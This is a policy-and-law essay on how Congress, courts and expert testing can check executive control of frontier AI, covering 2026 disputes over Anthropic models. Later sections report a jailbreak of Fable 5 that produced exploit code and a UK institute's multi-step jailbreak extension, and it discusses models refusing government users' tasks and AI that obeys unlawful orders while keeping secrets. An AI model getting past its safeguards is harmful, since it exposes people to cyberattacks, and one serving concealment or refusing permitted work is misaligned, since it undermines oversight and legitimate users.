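A president who can dismiss every agency head still depends on the employees under those heads. The federal government has nearly three million employees, too many for any president to watch. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a general used to obedience, would give orders from the Oval Office "and nothing will happen".

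*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) describes how government employees restrain a president. They can refuse an unlawful order, and the law protects them from punishment at work for refusing. If they obey, a later administration might prosecute them. They can also tell Congress or the press, as people did about the Pentagon Papers and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib. In a release review, a government tester whose superior asked for a more favorable result could refuse to sign the altered version or take the original to a congressional committee.

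The more employees an unlawful plan needs, the more likely it is that at least one will refuse to help or expose it. Suppose each employee has an independent 5% chance of doing so, a figure invented for illustration. The chance that all of them go along is then about 8% (0.95⁵⁰) if the plan needs 50 employees, and 77% if it needs only five.

The same friction also hinders lawful policy. If each of the 50 had a 1% chance of obstructing a lawful order they disliked, about 40% of such orders would be obstructed by at least one of them. Presidents of both parties have complained about this, with some reason.

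Legal protection for these employees has also weakened. *Slaughter* did not directly deal with junior officers or civil servants, but Jones Day thinks it "opens the door" to arguments that the president can dismiss them too. Gorsuch noted that a 2026 rule had already moved tens of thousands of additional posts into a category without the usual safeguards against dismissal.

### The unitary artificial executive

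AI could remove the need for many of these people. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture given eight months before *Slaughter*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025) argued that the real limit on presidents has been practical rather than constitutional. Lawyers who believe in a "unitary executive" hold that the president should control everything the executive does, but until now no president could have done so.

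Rozenshtein lists four ways AI could expand what a president can do. AI-driven attacks could make emergencies, and emergency powers, nearly permanent. Automated surveillance could detect every breach of every law, including minor breaches that Congress never expected anyone to prosecute. The government could use AI to flood the public with propaganda tailored to each citizen. And in national security, AI systems that nobody fully understands could act within seconds and under official secrecy, before Congress or a court knew anything had happened.

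Rozenshtein's fifth mechanism, control, bears most directly on checks inside the executive. Officials could train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then use it to check whether every memo and recommendation matched the president's wishes. Rozenshtein calls such a system a "cognitive proxy". It could also produce a presidential "opinion" on matters the president had never considered, such as a rule on wetlands permits. Staff would occasionally check a few of its answers with the president and correct the model.

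His main real example is modest compared with running a department. In 2025 DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting office, used Meta's Llama 2 to sort federal employees' replies to an email about resigning, and later used AI to assess whether their work was essential. Since then the government's inventory has reached 3,611 uses of AI, with 1,818 of them deployed or in pilot by April 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. Those totals measure how widely agencies are adopting AI, but not how often it replaces a person who might have refused an order.

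The argument also depends on the systems obeying the president. O'Keefe and colleagues expect them to obey by default, because the government will want obedient systems that keep its secrets, and a system has no career or conscience to protect. In the arithmetic above, fifty copies of one model would count as a single employee, since they would all respond to an order the same way. A developer can sometimes act as a check by restricting what its model may do, as Anthropic tried in its dispute with the Pentagon. But Rozenshtein observes that Meta could not have stopped DOGE from using Llama, because anyone can run the model on their own computers.

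Developers can choose how obedient an AI system is, though, so the government could buy systems built to refuse unlawful instructions or report them to Congress. Rozenshtein doubts that anyone yet knows how to teach a model what following the law means. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, adds that the law has gaps that a clever system could find without breaking any rule.

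### Congressional approval for government AI

In a paper published by the Institute for Law and AI, O'Keefe proposes that Congress approve the most dangerous systems one at a time. The title refers to the Senate's "advice and consent" on senior appointments. The Senate confirms only senior officials because confirming every employee would leave it no time for anything else. But if one AI system can do the work of a whole department, its design matters at least as much as the choice of the department's head.

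Under the proposal, Congress would first pass a law banning AI from certain "Protected Use Cases", which might include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and military deployments inside the country. To use a system for one of these, the president would send Congress a description of it, its test results, its safeguards and a list of who could operate it and why. Both houses, rather than the Senate alone, would then have to pass an ordinary law allowing that particular deployment, and the president would sign it. This is slower than Senate consent, but it meets the requirements of *Chadha*.

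Testing would need no approval, and neither would narrow systems that pose little threat to liberty. Officials who knowingly broke the ban, and companies that knowingly helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties. Congress would get its own research office, with separate majority and minority staff, so that it did not have to rely on the executive's account of the system.

The proposal cleverly keeps the system switched off if Congress does nothing. Under most laws, gridlock favours the president, who can carry on until Congress manages to stop him. But a divided Congress could also block useful systems for years, as O'Keefe more or less concedes. Enforcement would also be weak, because the Justice Department that would prosecute offenders answers to the president who wanted the system. And the president could veto the original ban.

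### Answering to the voters

A serious objection from people who favour presidential control is that nobody elected the civil servants who delay a policy, and that an AI system that faithfully carried out the president's wishes would give voters more of what they voted for. Rozenshtein himself sets out the argument that if only the president is elected by the whole nation, an AI that applies the president's preferences to millions of decisions looks like the height of democratic accountability. He considers this the absurd but logical end of the Supreme Court's theory. O'Keefe and colleagues also accept that AI could make government more responsive.

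The reply is strong when officials obstruct a lawful policy because they dislike it. It is much weaker when orders are unlawful, since voters elect a president to carry out the law. It also depends on voters finding out what the government has done, and they have often learned this from employees. Replacing those employees with AI systems that keep secrets would give the president more control and make it harder for voters to judge him.

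A cognitive proxy would undermine even the chain of dependence that Roberts took from Madison. If a model refused a company a licence because it predicted that the president would have wanted this, the president could say that he never considered the case, and there might be no official to dismiss if the prediction was wrong.

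## The courts: how a decision about a model can be challenged

The president can dismiss the Secretary of Commerce at will, but not the judge who reviews the Secretary's decision, because federal judges hold office for life. A developer that thinks officials have treated it unlawfully therefore has good reason to go to court, if a court will hear the case. Congress has made it difficult to challenge export controls in court, which officials used to stop Anthropic's models in June 2026.

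### Who can sue

A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could repair. When officials block a model, its developer has an obvious injury, but a customer, the American company Legion LegalTech, challenged the June letter. Legion claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, which it had built its platform on, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

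The government could have disputed Legion's standing to sue, because the letter restricted only foreigners' access. Legion lost access because Anthropic then switched the models off for everyone. But courts accept an indirect injury when a third party has reacted predictably to government action, as the Supreme Court held in a 2019 census case. Anthropic's reaction was predictable enough that Legion would probably have passed this test.

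OpenAI would have had a different problem if it had wanted to sue, because it held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request and there was no order for a judge to cancel. The Administrative Procedure Act allows challenges only to "final" action, roughly a decision that settles someone's rights or duties. A developer could try to prove coercion instead. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court confirmed that officials may not threaten insurers to punish a gun-rights group for its views. But that case was about speech, and a developer making a similar claim would have to testify against the officials who will review its next model.

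People who fear that officials have approved a dangerous model are in the weakest position to challenge the decision. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), a surveillance case, the Supreme Court held that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". A general fear of cyberattacks does not meet that standard. Even a neighbour with a more specific worry may fail. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), the Court rejected a challenge by Texas and a local landowner to a licence for storing nuclear waste because neither had been a party to the agency's proceeding. When a model is reviewed in secret, outsiders have no proceeding to join.

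Courts will therefore hear mostly challenges to refusals, brought by developers and customers, and hardly ever challenges to approvals. This gives officials who want to stay out of court a reason to approve. Gratton and Morelli's model suggests that officials also have a reputational incentive to refuse, but nobody knows which incentive is stronger.

### What export law leaves for a judge

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can normally set aside an agency's decision if it is arbitrary, lacks legal authority or violates required procedures. But section 4821 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control functions from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review. The Commerce Department can therefore change its export rules without inviting public comment, and a developer cannot ask a judge to decide whether an is-informed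 letter was reasonable. The main exception is for civil penalties, which the department may impose only after a formal hearing.

Earlier export laws had a similar exemption. The usual justification is that foreign trade is closely tied to diplomacy and defence, where judges have little experience. *Economic Security and the Separation of Powers* (Claussen and Meyer, 2024) is more critical. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and Claussen and Meyer argue that this power has moved to the executive partly because Congress delegated it broadly and partly because presidents habitually treat trade as a security matter.

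A challenger can still bring two kinds of claim despite the exemption. One is that the decision violated the Constitution. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a case about a dismissed CIA employee, the Supreme Court held that a statute does not bar constitutional claims unless Congress clearly says so.

The other is an *ultra vires* claim, meaning that the official acted entirely outside his powers. Such claims are hard to win, and in the Texas case the Supreme Court described this kind of claim as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington heard one from Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that the Commerce Department had put on an export blacklist over alleged forced labour. The company argued that the 2018 Act does not allow blacklisting for human rights abuses. The court asked whether the department had plainly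 violated a clear and mandatory prohibition, a test that did not require it to find the best reading of the Act, and found no such violation.

A developer challenging an export order can thus have the better legal argument and still lose.

### Is access to a hosted model an export?

The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, written after Bloomberg published the June letter, explains that the letter relied on two kinds of export: sending the model out of the country and releasing it to a foreign national. The regulations call the second kind a "deemed export" if it happens inside the United States. For example, handing controlled blueprints to a Chinese engineer in Ohio can count as exporting them to China.

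But a deemed export must be a release of technology or source code. Someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet sends a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights, design or code. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. The essay concludes that treating an exchange with a chatbot as a release would be "a considerable stretch".

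The government's best reply is to point to distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. If enough access lets a foreign laboratory copy a model's abilities, access starts to look like a transfer. The Harvard Law Review essay answers that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that computers run, even though programmers can, with effort, reconstruct the source code from it. This analogy is a good argument about the regulation but less reassuring about the danger, since Anthropic itself has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have extracted the abilities of American models through systematic questioning.

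*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), published three days after the letter and before its text was public, offers a narrower theory. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item. If a model explains how to build a controlled cyberweapon, the explanation might qualify as technology, and the user has certainly received it. This could support an order against particular kinds of output. But the letter to Anthropic covered the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone make.

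The weights are the easiest case, because anyone who has them has the model. They never leave Anthropic's computers in ordinary use, so a control on weights would mainly affect the company's foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that these employees may include the researchers needed to fix whatever problem worried the government.

Congress has also acted as if existing law does not cover remote access. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The bill would have been largely pointless if the department already had that power, although a vote by one house does not change the law and is weak evidence of what an earlier Congress meant in 2018.

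The letter also applied to every foreign national, while the military-intelligence regulation it cited covers only users from a short list of countries, including Russia and China. Is-informed letters about computer chips have typically named particular customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The mismatch between the letter and the regulation may help an *ultra vires* claim more than the argument about releases, because a judge can see it by comparing the two documents. The government would answer that the letter also cited the 2018 Act's provision for "interim controls" on emerging technologies, which is not limited to those countries.

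The restriction on hosted access would probably have failed under ordinary judicial review, but the government had at least an even chance of defending it under the review that section 4821 still allows.

Legion sued on 23 June, eleven days after the letter, and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, saying it was doing "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to the business, as The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported. A week later the department lifted the controls. Legion then dropped the suit, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. No court decided the question, so no ruling prevents the department from sending the same kind of letter again.

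### Constitutional objections to licences and fines

Section 4821 does not bar constitutional claims, and licensing could be challenged as a prior restraint, meaning a rule that people need official permission before they publish. Courts presume that prior restraints violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech, but they allow some. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court accepted licensing only if the censor decides within a short fixed time, a court can rule promptly, and the censor must prove that the film is unprotected.

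The closest precedent for software is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999). Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, but the government required an export licence. Two of three appeals judges in California ruled that the requirement was an unlawful prior restraint, because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another and the licensing rules had no firm time limit or court review. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. Litigants can therefore still draw on the opinion's arguments, but no court has to follow it.

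Model weights are harder to defend as speech than source code, because people can learn ideas by reading code but not by reading billions of numbers. A court might treat the weights as a machine. A model's answers are words, though, and Legion argued in its complaint that they are "informational materials", which American sanctions law protects from some controls. A researcher who publishes weights for others to study probably has a better claim than a company that sells access. This is a problem for safety because officials cannot recall published weights.

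A legislature could remove much of the risk by copying the film rules. If officials must decide within 30 days and then justify any refusal to a judge, the licence is much easier to defend, whether or not courts treat models as speech.

Fines raise another constitutional problem. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use its own in-house judge to fine a fund manager, George Jarkesy, for fraud. The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in cases that resemble common-law lawsuits, and the Court held that seeking fines for fraud is such a case. It kept an exception for "public rights", an ill-defined group of matters, traditionally including immigration and customs, that Congress may assign to agencies.

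Appeals courts soon disagreed about how far the ruling goes. The Federal Communications Commission had fined the large mobile phone companies for failing to protect customers' location data. In 2025 an appeals court in New Orleans cancelled AT&T's $57 million fine because no jury had been involved. Courts in New York and Washington upheld fines of $47 million against Verizon and $92 million against T-Mobile and Sprint. They reasoned that the companies could have had a jury trial if they had refused to pay and waited for the Justice Department to sue. The Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to hear the AT&T and Verizon cases.

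*Jarkesy* probably does not affect release decisions, because refusing a licence is not a fine. It does matter for penalties against a developer that ignores such a decision. An export penalty might fall under the public rights exception because of its link to foreign trade. A penalty for breaking a domestic safety rule is less likely to qualify, so the safe course is for Congress to have the Justice Department seek such penalties in an ordinary court.

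### What evidence the judge sees

In an ordinary challenge, the judge decides whether the agency's administrative record supports its decision, without holding a trial about the model. The record contains the material that officials had when they decided. For constitutional claims, judges often admit other evidence, such as sworn statements by company staff.

The June order shows why the record matters. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5 that made a cyberweapon operable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Rozenshtein recounts Anthropic's reply that the tester had found a few minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and other public models shared. The two accounts cannot both be right, and a judge who had the test results and could question the testers might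 have settled the matter.

Officials could say their assessment of the risk is secret, and under Executive Order 14409 the threshold for covered models is classified. Judges can read secret evidence in private, but the other side usually can't answer it.

The best test case for one-sided secret review is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which Congress created in 1978 to approve spying on suspected foreign agents inside the United States. The chief justice chooses its eleven members from sitting federal judges. Government lawyers present applications in secret, without telling the target. Between 1979 and 2012 the court rejected 11 of nearly 34,000 applications.

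That figure makes the court look more passive than it is. Its presiding judge told the Senate in 2013 that, over three months, the government had made substantive changes to about 24% of applications after questions from the court. But in 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. The court had approved all four, and its judges had little chance of noticing what the government left out.

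Since 2015 the surveillance court has been able to appoint outside lawyers with security clearances to argue against the government in important cases. A court reviewing a frontier model could appoint a cleared engineer as well as a cleared lawyer. The developer would help the court more than a surveillance target would, because it knows the model better than the government does and already employs people with clearances.

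Ordinary courts have other ways to limit secret evidence. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the federal appeals court in Washington considered a presidential order requiring a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind farms near a naval site. The court would not review the president's security judgement, but it ruled that the company must see the unclassified evidence and have a chance to rebut it. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law forcing a sale of TikTok without considering the classified evidence the government had offered. Justice Gorsuch wrote that he was pleased the court had not considered it, because TikTok's lawyers had not seen it.

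### One dispute, two courts

The fullest test of judicial review in an AI case came from a dispute over military contracts. The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms of use banned "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses" instead, and it refused.

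On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing business with the company. In early March Hegseth formally labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Congress had given the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, exclusive authority to hear challenges under one of them, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

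Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California blocked the government's actions on 26 March. On 27 August, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The D.C. Circuit refused emergency relief in April and ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one on 25 September, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

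| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| First ruling after Anthropic sued | 17 days: government's actions blocked | 30 days: emergency relief refused |
| Main ruling | 171 days: for Anthropic | 200 days: for the department |
| Free speech | Officials retaliated against protected speech | The department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
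| Notice to the company | Required before the penalty | Sufficient afterwards |

Part of the difference comes from the wording of the two statutes. Just Security notes that Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. An American company that openly insists on its contract is unlikely to fit that description. Section 4713 covers "any person" who may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its use.

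The majority in Washington read "manipulate" as requiring no bad motive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), it wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It was enough for the majority that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour every time it trains a new version. The judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute.

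Henderson thought the words around "manipulate" limited its meaning. "Sabotage" and "maliciously" describe deliberate subversion, so "manipulate", a general verb at the end of the list, should mean something similar. She warned that any replacement supplier would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label. Her reading is more persuasive than the majority's, under which the definition could cover every frontier developer, since they all shape their models through training. The only real limit would then be the Secretary's own judgement that national security requires the exclusion.

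The courts disagreed about free speech and fair procedure even though both applied the same Constitution to the same dispute, so the wording of the statutes cannot explain that disagreement. Lin looked closely at what officials had said and done. The usage limits had been in place for two years, during which the department gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Officials first mentioned a supply-chain risk after the dispute became public. Hegseth had also threatened to use a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, and the department kept negotiating after it announced the penalties. The government's only written rationale was a four-page memo, based partly on the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of a critic.

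The D.C. Circuit started with the department's worry that Claude might not work when needed. It noted that the model's built-in restrictions had stopped government users' tasks more than once, and that the two sides had disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Lin had examined one refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and found it harmless because the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and Anthropic promptly helped fix the problem.

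Lin's evidence makes it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage. It is weaker against the milder fear that a model might refuse an order during an operation. Lin accepted that a government may choose a supplier it trusts more, and neither of her rulings required the department to buy anything from Anthropic. The two decisions also covered somewhat different acts, since hers included the president's order and Hegseth's ban on unrelated business with contractors. A court could consistently find those acts retaliatory and still uphold the department's removal of Claude from its own systems.

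Even so, much of the difference between the rulings came from how far the judges deferred to the department. The judges in Washington accepted its account of its reasons and of the urgency, while Lin checked both against the evidence. When the Washington judges refused emergency relief in April, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in an active military conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

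Lin rejected only one of Anthropic's major claims, that the president's order exceeded his authority and violated the separation of powers. The company won on free speech, fair procedure and the wording of statutes.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress's discussions suggest that Congress had different threats in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will probably agree to a rehearing. His reason is that since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The request was still pending in November, so for now a military department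 may exclude a developer for insisting on its own terms.

### How judges treat technical judgement

Judges have argued for half a century about how closely they should examine science. The classic exchange came in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), when the D.C. Circuit upheld limits on lead in petrol by five votes to four. The evidence that lead from exhaust fumes harmed people was suggestive but incomplete. Two judges in the majority wrote separately about what a court should do in such a case.

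David Bazelon thought it dangerous for "technically illiterate judges" to weigh scientific evidence. He wanted courts to focus on procedure by making agencies disclose their data and assumptions and respond to critics, so that other scientists could find mistakes. Harold Leventhal replied that judges must learn enough of the science to tell whether the agency had reasoned sensibly. He argued that Congress gives agencies great power on the understanding that courts will keep them within the law, and that a court that looks only at procedure gives up part of that job.

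Two years later, the Supreme Court ruled out much of Bazelon's method. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), which reversed one of his opinions, it held that courts generally may not make agencies follow more procedures than Congress has required. The Court then limited Leventhal's method in *Baltimore Gas* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that buried nuclear waste would never leak, which nobody could prove. The Court unanimously accepted the assumption because the Commission was making predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science", where a court should be "at its most deferential".

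Government lawyers could quote that sentence in almost any case about frontier AI. At the May 2026 hearing, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and she and Katsas suggested that its unpredictability helped to justify treating it as a risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Lin, by contrast, reasoned that opacity could not justify singling out Anthropic, because the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. Her reasoning is better than theirs when officials treat one company differently from its competitors, but it would not help a developer challenge a rule that applied to every opaque model.

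*Baltimore Gas* also supports less deference than the famous sentence suggests. The Commission was an expert body that had held public proceedings and disclosed the uncertainty in its assumption. A Secretary of Commerce who sends a confidential letter with no technical findings has done none of that. Later that month, in *State Farm*, a car safety case, the Court set aside an agency's decision because the agency had failed to explain it properly. Together, the rulings give officials a lot of freedom on hard scientific questions once they have shown their reasoning.

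For 40 years, courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright* (2024). Courts must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may still find that Congress left a choice to the agency. The ruling did not change how courts review an agency's findings of fact, which generally stand if the evidence reasonably supports them.

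Suppose a statute forbids releasing a model that can "reliably" break into a defended network, and in a government test the model succeeds in 12 of 40 attempts. A judge would normally accept the count. Whether 30% is "reliable" depends partly on the word's meaning, which the judge has the final authority to decide under *Loper Bright*. If the statute instead told the agency to define "reliably", the judge would only check that the definition was within the limits Congress had set and that the agency had explained it. Congress can therefore decide how much control judges have over a technical standard.

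*Loper Bright* probably won't help developers much in an export case, because the Court based that decision on the Administrative Procedure Act, and section 4821 exempts export controls from the relevant part of that Act.

### How fast, and with what result

Lin's first ruling took 17 days, which is quick for a federal court. The June controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days. Even if Anthropic had sued on the first day and a judge had ruled as quickly, the ruling would have come at about the time the controls ended. A short ban is therefore almost immune from judicial review, even though a few weeks can matter a great deal to a company whose competitors are still selling.

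A plaintiff can ask for a temporary order within days, but must show that it is likely to win and will suffer harm that money cannot repair. The judge also weighs the public interest. When officials cite a cyberattack or a war, the public interest can outweigh a company's losses, as it did in the D.C. Circuit's April decision.

Winning in court may not get the model released either. When a court finds an agency's reasons inadequate, it usually sends the decision back, and the agency can reach the same result with better reasons. Since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), federal judges can generally issue injunctions that protect only the plaintiffs, so an injunction for Legion would not necessarily have helped Anthropic's other customers. The Administrative Procedure Act may let a court cancel an ordinary agency decision for everyone, but it is unavailable for export orders.

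Courts can rule quickly when a statute sets a deadline. The TikTok law sent challenges straight to the D.C. Circuit and set a ban to take effect on 19 January 2025. The Supreme Court took the case on 18 December 2024, heard it on 10 January and ruled a week later. An AI statute could instead put the deadline pressure on the government, by having an emergency order lapse after, say, 21 days unless a judge has confirmed it. Officials could still stop a dangerous model immediately, but they would have to start gathering evidence right away to keep the order in force.

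## Technical expertise: who can check the evidence

The official who signs an emergency order and the judge who must confirm it within 21 days both need evidence about what the model can do. Most of that evidence comes from the company that built the model. If nobody in government can test companies' claims, dividing legal powers among three branches may make little difference, because all three will rely on the same source.

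### Formal and real authority

The German sociologist Max Weber described the general problem in *Economy and Society* (1922). He wrote that a political master, whether a parliament, a president or the people, is like an amateur facing experts when dealing with trained officials. Officials add to this advantage by keeping what they know secret. Weber thought only business owners could know more than the officials, and only within their own trades.

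The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole modeled how information affects control over decisions in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). Formal authority is the right to decide. Real authority is effective control over the decision, and it goes to whoever is informed.

In the model, a boss and a subordinate must choose among projects that look alike at first, although some would be disastrous. Each can make an effort to learn more. A boss who learns enough picks the project she prefers. A boss who learns nothing accepts the subordinate's proposal, provided their interests are close enough, because choosing blindly would be worse. If the boss is informed with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, the subordinate effectively decides with probability

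(1 − *E*) · *e*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an official understands a model well enough to judge it 20% of the time and its developer does so 90% of the time. The official has the legal right to decide every case, but the developer effectively decides the 72% (0.8 × 0.9) in which only the developer understands the model well enough. If better testing raises the official's figure to 60%, the developer's share falls to 36% without any change in the law.

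Aghion and Tirole also found that a closely supervised subordinate has less reason to find things out, because he expects the boss to overrule him. A developer might likewise search less hard for faults, or share fewer of them, if officials could use the results against it. Ma (2026) reported in *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, made a similar prediction after the June order.

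The model fits licensing imperfectly because an uninformed official can still refuse a licence. Such an official may therefore refuse blindly, or give real authority to another informed party whom they trust more than the developer.

None of the three branches is in a strong position to check the evidence. Congress learns about frontier models largely from witnesses, many of whom work for developers. Courts rely on what the parties and the agency submit. The executive has the most expertise, through the NSA and CAISI, but it has been losing outside advice. Riddle (2026) reports in *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* that the government has dismissed hundreds of the volunteer experts who advise it on research since Trump took office.

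Frontier AI companies have the models, the computing power and most of the specialists. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told a House hearing in July that people able to test models could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Computing power matters because a model may succeed at a hard task only after many expensive attempts. The UK AI Security Institute has warned that low-budget tests can therefore understate a model's abilities, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

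Government testers also depend on developers for access. Sawaf (2026) argues in *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance* that even laws and executive orders reach AI systems only through their providers' reporting and cooperation. After the June controls ended, Anthropic offered the government earlier access to its models, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for their tests. The offer is useful, but testers who depend on a developer's staff and computers are badly placed to contradict that developer.

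### The jailbreak behind the June order

Amazon researchers found the jailbreak while testing Fable 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June, and told Anthropic about it. On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned it to White House officials during a call he had scheduled on another subject. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the officials encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and that he did so the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic about a day after Jassy's call.

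Amazon had mixed interests. It has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies much of the company's computing, but it also develops its own models.

Anthropic and David Sacks, who gave the two sides' main public accounts, agree that Amazon got past a safeguard but disagree about what that proved.

| Disputed point | Administration's side | Anthropic's side | Evidence from others |
|---|---|---|---|
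| What the method produced | Sacks: the "operability of a cyber weapon" | Several software flaws and, for one of them, code showing how to exploit it | A security executive who read Amazon's report saw ordinary defensive work |
| Whether other models could do the same | An official: no other model met the bar that Mythos had set | Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit code | None published |
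| Whether Anthropic refused to act | Sacks: it would neither fix the flaw nor withdraw the model | It had 90 minutes' notice and no details of the threat | None, since the calls were private |
| How strong the safeguards were | Too weak to keep Mythos's abilities from the public | Thousands of hours of testing had found no jailbreak that worked broadly | The UK institute extended a jailbreak to several steps of a simulated misuse |

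The security executive was Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security. She told Axios that Amazon's researchers had asked questions that normal defenders would ask. Her assessment is informed, but Anthropic chose her and showed her the report.

Anthropic's best evidence is its comparison with other models. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published when the controls ended, names the models that the company gave the same tasks. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, found the same flaws. Even Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, could produce the exploit code. Anyone with Amazon's report could repeat this comparison, and the administration has published nothing comparable. But Anthropic's first account, on 12 June, left out the exploit code and described the method as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

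The official's claim and Anthropic's comparison can both be true. Mythos may be far better at hacking than any other model, while Amazon's method unlocked only abilities that other models already had. But the comparison doesn't rule out that someone could push the method further. The UK institute's work on Fable's safeguards is a reason to take that possibility seriously, because one of its testers said that two more days of work had extended a jailbreak so that it "sometimes" allowed several malicious steps in a row (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

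CAISI was the obvious body to check the evidence before the order. In June, it seems to have tested the model days before the model went offline, and its head had reportedly been briefed on what the model could do. But this had little influence on the decision, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which describes a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), technology policy specialist Martijn Rasser argues that an emergency review can test one specific claim against results the government already has, rather than examine a model from scratch. He thinks this is possible in 72 hours.

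The department that signed the letter had some of the expertise the government needed, but the government apparently made little use of it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed boss listens to an informed subordinate because she expects to gain from the advice. A secretary under pressure from the White House may not expect to gain from a test result that contradicts it. A duty to give written reasons that respond to the testers would have made the result harder to ignore.

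The White House also acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to a Semafor report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this suspicion in their conversations about the jailbreak. If the suspicion did influence the decision, even a perfect test of Amazon's method would have addressed only part of the government's case.

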